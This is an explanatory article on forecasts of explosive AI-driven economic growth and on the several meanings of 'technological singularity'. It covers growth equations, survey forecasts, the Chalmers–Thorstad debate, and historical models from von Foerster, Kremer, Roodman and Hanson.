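# Forecasts of explosive economic growth and technological singularity from AI: what they rest on and how far they can be tested

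## What the forecasts claim and how growth is measured

Economists' and AI researchers' estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise economic growth range from almost nothing to a tenfold acceleration. Growth at the fast end is called explosive, meaning that output rises by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the usual rate. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, traces this usage to Holden Karnofsky. Some writers also expect a technological singularity, a term with several meanings, most of which involve change too fast for people to follow.

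Near the low end of the forecasts, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points a year for a decade, a middling figure among those in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of economic growth of "30%/year and beyond" by the end of the decade (quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

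Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US output of goods and services at over $30 trillion a year. At 2% annual growth, $30 trillion would become $36.6 trillion after ten years. An extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year would add about $250 billion, or 0.7%, to that total. At 30% annual growth, output would reach $414 trillion after ten years, about eleven times the total at 2%.

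| Annual growth | Time for output to double | US output after ten years, from $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | $36.6 trillion |
| 2.07% | 34 years | $36.8 trillion |
| 4% | 17.7 years | $44.4 trillion |
| 15% | 5.0 years | $121 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $414 trillion |

The 4% row is roughly the growth rate that experts told Karger and colleagues they expect if AI advances very rapidly. The 15% row is the growth rate that Anthropic's most extreme scenario reaches by 2030. (Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for this rate; yearly compounding gives 5.0.) AI Frontiers puts the gap between forecasts at nearly $1 quadrillion by 2035, which is too high for a single year's output because ten years of 30% growth would bring annual output to a little over $0.4 quadrillion.

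### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that labour and property within a country produce, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Growth forecasts normally refer to real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, US output rose at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars but only 4.3% in real terms, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

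The bureau had first estimated real growth for that quarter at 3.4%, so the revision to 4.3% added 0.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original rate. Readers can easily confuse these two measures in forecasts of AI's effect. Raising 2% growth by 10% gives 2.2%, while raising it by ten percentage points gives 12%.

One quarter's growth is also weak evidence of a trend. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, quarterly real growth ranged from 0.5% to 4.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) and the later revision. That 3.9-point range is more than fifty times the yearly gain that Acemoglu expects from AI.

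Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) computes it as the number of people times their average income. Tom Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the report's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, has become the usual one. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so 30% would be ten times that rate. It would be fifteen times the growth rate of output per person in the richest countries, which has been about 2% a year.

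Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs taken together. If a bakery bakes 3% more loaves with the same ovens, flour and hours of work, its TFP has risen by 3%. Statisticians estimate TFP growth for a whole economy indirectly, by subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital from output growth and attributing the remainder to better technology and organisation. A TFP forecast differs from a GDP forecast because better technology usually leads firms to invest more as well, which raises GDP further. Acemoglu's 0.07 points refer to TFP, while Davidson's 30% refers to GWP.

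### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and AI raises that to 3%, either for ten years, after which growth falls back to 2%, or permanently. After ten years, output in both cases is 10% above the path without AI, so nobody could tell them apart. After fifty years, output is still 10% above that path if the boost was temporary, but 63% above it if the boost was permanent. Economists call the temporary boost a level effect and the permanent one a growth effect.

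Many published forecasts give a total change in level rather than a yearly growth rate. Arnon, using the Wharton budget model, projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Karger and colleagues convert this to less than 0.04 percentage points of extra growth a year in the long run. Confusing levels with rates can badly distort the debate. Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total over ten years, while the 18% in a growth scenario from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is a yearly rate. The gap between them is about 250-fold when both are expressed per year, not the "25-fold" that AI Frontiers describes.

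### The growth equation

A single equation covers most of the growth paths in dispute:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology (or of output), dA/dt is its yearly increase, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r measures how strongly the present level feeds further increase. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). How this rate changes as A rises depends on whether r is below, equal to or above 1.

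- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r equals 1, the growth rate stays at k whatever the size of A. This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate climbs as A climbs, so each doubling takes less time. Growth is then super-exponential. In this equation it is also singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, 1/((r−1)g) years away, where g is the growth rate at the start. Such growth is called hyperbolic, after the curve that r = 2 produces.

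With r = 2 and a starting growth rate of 2% a year, A first doubles in 25 years, rather than the 35 it would take if growth stayed at 2%. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (12.5 years, then 6.25, and so on), so the total never passes 50 years. Growth reaches 30% a year only in year 47. After ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting value, and about eighteen days remain before the equation gives infinity.

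The date is very sensitive to r. Starting from the same 2% growth rate, the singularity is 100 years away if r is 1.5 and 500 years away if r is 1.1.

Davidson's longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), includes a curve that fits world output since 10,000 BCE and goes to infinity by 2047. No economy can produce an infinite amount, but Davidson replies that every model holds only within certain bounds and that this one could still be informative before it breaks down. Some super-exponential growth never reaches a singularity. If the first doubling of output takes 25 years, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, then each doubling is quicker than the last. The total time still has no upper limit, so output never becomes infinite. Davidson notes that some models of explosive growth behave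 this way, with a growth rate that rises for ever but stays finite.

### Labour, capital and ideas

In growth models, r generally depends on three inputs: labour, capital and ideas. Labour is people's work, which spending cannot quickly increase because a population grows at its own pace. Capital means machines, buildings and computers, and a country can have more of them next year by investing part of this year's output. Ideas are designs, methods and discoveries, such as a drug formula or a chip layout, which everyone can use at once without using them up.

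Adding capital alone soon brings diminishing returns. Davidson imagines giving the world's workers a billion good laptops, then another billion, and so on. By the eleventh billion, another laptop would improve hardly anyone's work. But twice as many workers in twice as many factories can make twice as much from the same designs, so if the stock of designs also doubles, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Labour is probably the only major input that an economy cannot expand in step with its output today, according to *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. Much of the dispute is over what would happen if AI removed that limit.

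Ideas also tend to get harder to find as knowledge advances. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies a standard equation for this to software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is now the quality of AI software, and E is the research labour that goes into improving it. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labour, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed research staff, the equation has the same form as the earlier one with r = 1 − β, so growth slows whenever β is positive. If AI systems do the research, and their effective number rises in proportion to A, then r becomes 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

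### Tasks and how far one can replace another

Economists often use a task model because AI does not take over all labour at once. In this model, output comes from many separate tasks, each done by people or by machines. In Anthropic's example of a nurse's day, AI may chart patients' vital signs or order the ward's supplies, and it can help draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient.

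The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose a hospital ward's output depends equally on paperwork and bedside care, and AI increases the paperwork tenfold while bedside care stays the same. If the two were perfect substitutes, the ward's output would rise to 5.5 times its old level. At σ = 1 it would rise to about 3.2 times, and at σ = 0.5 to only 1.8 times. When σ is below 1, output also has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited paperwork could at most double the ward's output. If nurses used all the time they saved to provide more bedside care, the ceiling would rise to four times the old level.

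The tasks that impose such a ceiling are weak links. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5. They base this value on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations and acknowledge that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### Predictions, probabilities and scenarios

Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. Their results include overall predictions, probabilities and conditional forecasts, which people often confuse. The median respondent in every group predicted US growth of 2.5% a year, all things considered. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Economists also forecast growth of 3.5% if progress is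 rapid, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Quoting the 3.5% without that condition misreports what economists expect.

A scenario need not come with a probability. Korinek and colleagues present futures in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, and state that these "are not predictions". They aim to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that decision-makers test their plans against several scenarios rather than try to predict which one will occur.

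Probabilities of explosive growth need the same care because they usually combine two uncertain steps. Davidson gives at least 10% for this century, based on a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance above one third that explosive growth follows, though an appendix to the longer study puts the overall figure at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider a tenfold acceleration plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but warn against high confidence. Epoch AI's summary of their work gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both occur this century. Karger and colleagues instead report the same work as giving explosive growth a probability of roughly 50% if such AI is developed. This second figure is conditional, so if the AI had a 60% chance of arriving, the overall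 probability would be only about 30%.

These forecasts start from different kinds of reasoning. David Roodman, who fitted the curve that reaches infinity by 2047, started from economic history, over which growth has sped up greatly. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what standard growth models imply once machines can replace workers. Other researchers focus on the possibility that AI research will accelerate itself. Philippe Aghion and co-authors have modelled an economy in which essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back all the rest. Acemoglu estimates what AI can profitably do within about a decade and finds a small gain. The economists whom *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* labels economic skeptics may expect very capable AI fairly soon but doubt it will transform the economy before the 2040s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects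 growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, in which case GDP statistics would give no warning.

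## Four meanings of "technological singularity"

David Roodman's curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense because it goes to infinity by 2047. Most people who speak of a technological singularity instead mean that machines will design ever better machines, that nobody can predict what follows the arrival of superhuman minds, or that technological change keeps speeding up.

The different meanings of "technological singularity" have long been confused. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same thing. Evidence for a singularity in one sense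 is often not evidence for one in another sense, and only some of the meanings concern economic growth.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

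The first step in Good's argument follows almost from the definition. An explosion also requires the process to repeat, with each machine building a better successor. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good took this for granted. If each round of improvement is much smaller than the last, or takes much longer, progress slows and no explosion occurs.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that is only weak evidence against his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed. A machine that outperformed people at every part of AI research without speeding up AI progress would be much stronger evidence against it.

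### Vinge's limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, first used the word "singularity" in print in 1983, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In his 1993 essay, the singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, and it marks "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran these mental trials far faster than people do would be as hard for people to foresee as people are for animals.

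Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people linked so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain. Vinge also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. For example, a dog's mind might never reach a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years. The case for a limit to prediction is stronger for minds of a different order, since people can at least imagine what a faster version of themselves would do.

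Vinge based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also describes how the singularity might fail to happen. Estimates of the brain's computing power varied enormously in 1993, and a minority of researchers at a workshop Vinge describes suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then have levelled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, leaving the world with very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

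### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, emphasized the pace of change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) starts from the observation that a technology such as the vacuum tube improves quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argued that another technology then takes over, and that each generation of tools makes the next one faster to build. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate.

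In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that growth rates would remain finite but become so extreme that people without technological enhancement would experience a rupture in history. He saw doubly exponential growth in computing, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If something grows by 2% a year and that rate doubles every twenty years, it will grow by 32% a year after eighty years and by more than 1,000% a year after 180 years, but it will never become infinite.

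Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, so that human intelligence would grow along with artificial intelligence instead of falling behind it, as it does in Good's account.

The thesis depends on new technologies arriving in time to replace those that reach their limits. If computing power per dollar stopped rising for several decades and nothing replaced the silicon chip, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. Kurzweil's charts of historical milestones are weaker evidence than the hardware trends, because the person drawing the chart chooses the milestones, and recent ones come to mind more easily.

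### The mathematical singularity of Solomonoff and Moravec

In the earlier example with r = 2, each doubling took half as long as the one before. If computing power followed that pattern and first doubled in two years, all the doublings together would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and computing power in the model would then be infinite.

Doubling times could shrink like this if computers did the research that makes computers faster. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, turned the idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only people do the research, and that doubling the research community halves that time. The equations are:

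dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. The constant A is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving time when c is 1. Combining the two equations gives:

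dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, growth is eventually hyperbolic, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff put this time at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact solutions are slightly shorter, at 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the time less than five times as long. With R = 0.1, the research community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before c becomes infinite.

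To get a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware matching one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion that year and would cost $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would put the infinity at about 2036. That assumes researchers have by then found a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff thought could take from one to fifty years. The essay's online transcriber adds up all the stages and gets a range of 2022 to 2076.

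Hans Moravec, a roboticist, derived a similar curve in 1999 from the assumption that each unit of new knowledge multiplies computing speed by a fixed factor. While people do the research, knowledge accumulates at a constant rate and speed grows exponentially. Once computers do the research, knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed, and speed follows the curve 1/(T − t), in suitable units, which goes to infinity as time t approaches T. The equations do not determine T, though Moravec elsewhere forecast human-level robots for about 2050.

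Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that point, and expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold first. Solomonoff thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past gains had required entirely new technologies, and confidence in those not yet discovered was "a faith based on performance of the past". Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real infinity.

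### Which claims imply which

An intelligence explosion can happen without a mathematical singularity. In the growth equation from the previous section, A reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent r is above 1. Ord shows that a slightly weaker feedback, dA/dt = A log(A), produces doubly exponential growth, which eventually exceeds any exponential but stays finite at every date. AI abilities could therefore explode while following Kurzweil's type of curve.

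An infinity in a model also does not imply an explosion of intelligence. Many recent models let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so when A rises, the same chips can run more AI workers, each no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Some models of economic history reach infinity without AI, because a larger population has more ideas, which in turn support a larger population.

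Vinge's limit to prediction could be reached without either. One generation of strongly superhuman minds, produced biologically and unable to improve on itself, might be enough to make human forecasts unreliable. An intelligence explosion would probably produce such a limit too, although some forecasts would still hold, such as those based on the speed of light.

None of this guarantees a jump in GDP. AI systems could become much better at AI research while construction, nursing and clinical trials continue at their old pace. Those slower tasks would then limit output, as bedside care did in the hospital ward. An explosion might also stay inside a few laboratories for a time, and statisticians would then have little to measure beyond the laboratories' spending.

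Fast growth does not require superintelligence. If factories could make machines with ordinary human skills, the supply of labour would no longer limit growth, and output could grow as fast as the factories could multiply. Vinge expected that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches", which he did not count as the singularity. Growth at a steady 30% a year is not a mathematical singularity either.

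### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at or above the human level, "AI+" for machine intelligence above that level, and "AI++" for machine intelligence as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

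1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Each line applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest in building the systems. Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. The second premise assumes that people will reach AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm that improves with more computing power. Copying a brain without understanding it might not be such a method.

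The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers supported with a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10% more capable than its predecessor, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the first system. But if each gain is only nine tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the total improvement stays below threefold however many generations follow. In *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) still concluded that there will be superintelligence within centuries unless specific defeating conditions hold.

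David Thorstad, another philosopher, rejects the growth assumption behind the third premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Chalmers's evidence included the gap between Alan Turing and an average person, where a modest difference in ability led to a very large difference in what each could design. Thorstad objects that this comparison covers a narrow range of intelligence and cannot show that the returns to greater ability continue far above that range.

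Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the usual rate of progress in computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ord answers this objection, though not in a reply to Thorstad. When AI systems do the research, harder ideas alone do not rule out even a mathematical singularity, because the extra research labour can outweigh the growing difficulty, as in the software equation from the previous section. Researchers have tried to measure whether it does. But the models behind this answer mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labour, so they support a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Ord treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

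The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer in general terms. If AI makes nine tenths of the work in a research project instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the project goes at most ten times faster. Thorstad adds that physical limits, such as the size of transistors and the supply of energy, must end any period of accelerating growth. Few defenders of an explosion deny this, but they disagree with Thorstad about how far AI could go first. Ord thinks the plateau might lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

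A further objection, from Thorstad, is that exponential increases in hardware have brought only roughly linear gains in performance at games such as chess. The force of this objection depends on how performance is measured. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a player whose rating rises linearly improves their odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. General intelligence has no comparable scale, so it is hard to confirm or refute the claim that a system is "orders of magnitude more intelligent".

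### Clark's claim that the singularity has begun

On October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. His lecture, *Inside the Event Horizon*, describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up (text in Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He later defined it in *Import AI 480* as the period when progress outruns people's ability to make sense of it.

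Clark's version is closest to Kurzweil's accelerating change. He quotes Vinge in the lecture, but his threshold is lower, since people can fall behind in understanding new results long before they have to discard all their models of the future. His argument doesn't require any quantity to go to infinity. The $44 trillion figure for US output in 2030 comes from the extreme scenario in Anthropic's economic model, which is not a prediction. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), based on a Reuters story, described the singularity as AI development outpacing human control, which is a different claim from Clark's.

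Clark's evidence is mostly about what AI can do. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially scored in the high eighties on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and its score rose to 98% after the experts found errors in their own answers. The physics result directly supports the idea that people are struggling to keep up. Neither result measures the pace of science as a whole, which Clark expects to accelerate "in the coming years".

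Clark does not claim that Good's explosion is fully under way. In the newsletter issue before the lecture, Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the year estimated earlier.

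## The argument from the long history of growth

One argument for explosive growth is based on economic history rather than a theory of how AI works. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. At a steady 2% a year, output would have grown that much in 542 years, so growth must have been far slower than 2% for most of the past twelve thousand years.

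Estimates of world population indicate how slowly the economy grew before 1700. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a series that rises from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to 0.58 billion around 1693, an average of 0.04% a year. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output grew at much the same pace as population. A forecaster in 1700 who expected that average to continue would have been badly wrong. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, little more than 1% of the time since 10,000 BCE.

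Most economists expect growth to slow this century as populations level off and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) calls this a reasonable "inside view", based on present circumstances, and tests it against an "outside view", based on the historical record. Historically, the world economy has usually grown faster when it was larger. If the cause of that pattern is only suspended, 2% growth may be temporary.

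### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois made the best-known forecast of this kind. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be different. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may cope better with nature than a smaller one. In their model the growth rate therefore rises with the number of people, N:

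dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + 1/k. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and fitted a curve by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here t is the calendar year. The fitted k of 0.990 makes r about 2.01, so growth is hyperbolic. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%, and the final date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The decimal 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and the authors chose Friday the 13th, which Yakovenko notes was von Foerster's birthday.

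Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they forecast that population would approach infinity only if it kept growing as it had over the previous two millennia, and they wanted people to prevent that with a "peoplo-stat", a control that would cut the birth rate by about half. Because the forecast was conditional, Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the doomsday as tongue-in-cheek. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), some mathematicians and demographers took it seriously and called it "ridiculous" in letters to *Science*, and textbooks cited the equation, usually at face value, into the 1980s.

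### When and why the forecast failed

The date passed three weeks ago with about 8.3 billion people alive (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The equation did well for decades before it failed.

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population (rounded) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | Actual 8% higher |
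| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion | Actual 10% lower |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | Equation 3.4 times too high |

Writers date the failure to anywhere between the 1960s and the 1990s, depending on whether they look at the population's growth rate or its size. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives only 1.7% for 1968, so the population was then growing faster than the equation implied. The equation's rate passed 2.1% at the end of 1979, when actual growth was already below its peak. That agrees with *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s.

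The population total fell behind the curve later than the growth rate did because it had started out ahead. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found it still ahead in 1994, while SciTechDaily dates the shortfall from about 1993. Someone checking only the total would have noticed the break about fifteen years later than someone checking the growth rate.

The cause was a fall in births. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is close to the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had called for, though it happened without worldwide control. They were right that food production would keep up, but if they meant the forecast literally, they wrongly assumed that people who could feed more children would go on having them.

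### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population figures going back a million years. In Kremer's model, each person has roughly the same chance of finding a useful idea, and everyone can then use it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. In a poor society, better technology also produces more food, so more children survive and the population grows until income per person falls back near subsistence. Population therefore keeps pace with technology.

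Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, a population of a billion grows by 0.5%. The yearly increase is then proportional to the square of the population, which is almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated four regions from one another: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. When Europeans renewed contact after 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size, with Eurasia and Africa ahead and Tasmania last. The model predicts this ranking if larger regions held more people and so had more ideas. With so few regions, though, differences in crops, animals and climate could explain much of the ranking.

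The loop broke because higher output stopped producing more people to have ideas, although ideas still raised output. As countries grew richer, families had fewer children, and extra output raised living standards instead of population.

If machines could do research, they might restore the feedback loop. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as cancelling von Foerster's singularity, and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. An economy can add computers faster than people, so the loop could run faster than it ever did in Kremer's data. History gives some reason to think that more researchers speed up growth, but it includes no case where the researchers were machines.

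### Roodman's fit to world output

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, studied output instead of population, partly because output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. Output has also stayed closer to the old pattern. On a graph with suitably scaled axes, world output since 10,000 BCE lies near a straight line that, if extended, reaches infinity in 2047.

A smooth curve leaves out events such as the fall of Rome and the Black Death. Roodman therefore built a model in which growth tends to rise with output but random shocks also push it up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows. The mathematics resembles that used to price stock options. In one of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527 for histories starting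 that early. For simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

The model gives a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes, although Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. An explosion is therefore almost certain if the model is right, but this probability is not evidence that the model is right. Roodman's ranges allow for random events and errors in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

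The curve also has support in ordinary growth theory. Robert Solow's standard model, from the 1950s, assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, which keeps growth steady. Roodman lets society invest in technology as it does in machines and skills. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold.

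Roodman does not expect infinite output. New inventions take time to spread, and that alone would keep output finite. When he adds natural resources that the economy can exhaust, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, with AI the most plausible route to another explosion, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

The curve already overestimates growth. It passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which, for a curve of this shape, implies growth of about 8.5% a year in 2026. World growth is nearer 3%. Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives even odds of 30% growth by 2043, so growth would have to rise about tenfold in 17 years to match the median forecast.

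### Hanson's growth modes

According to Roodman, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson was the first to study economic output over such a long span. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) explains the acceleration differently, as long periods of roughly exponential growth that sped up when a new way of living replaced an old one. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 among farmers and every 15 in the industrial economy.

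The change from hunting to farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and the change to industry made it 60 times faster. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time of world output to between three weeks and three months. In Hanson's fit, each mode of growth multiplied world output a few hundred times before the next replaced it. Industry has now multiplied output by about as much, which Hanson took as a weak sign that a new mode could begin within a century.

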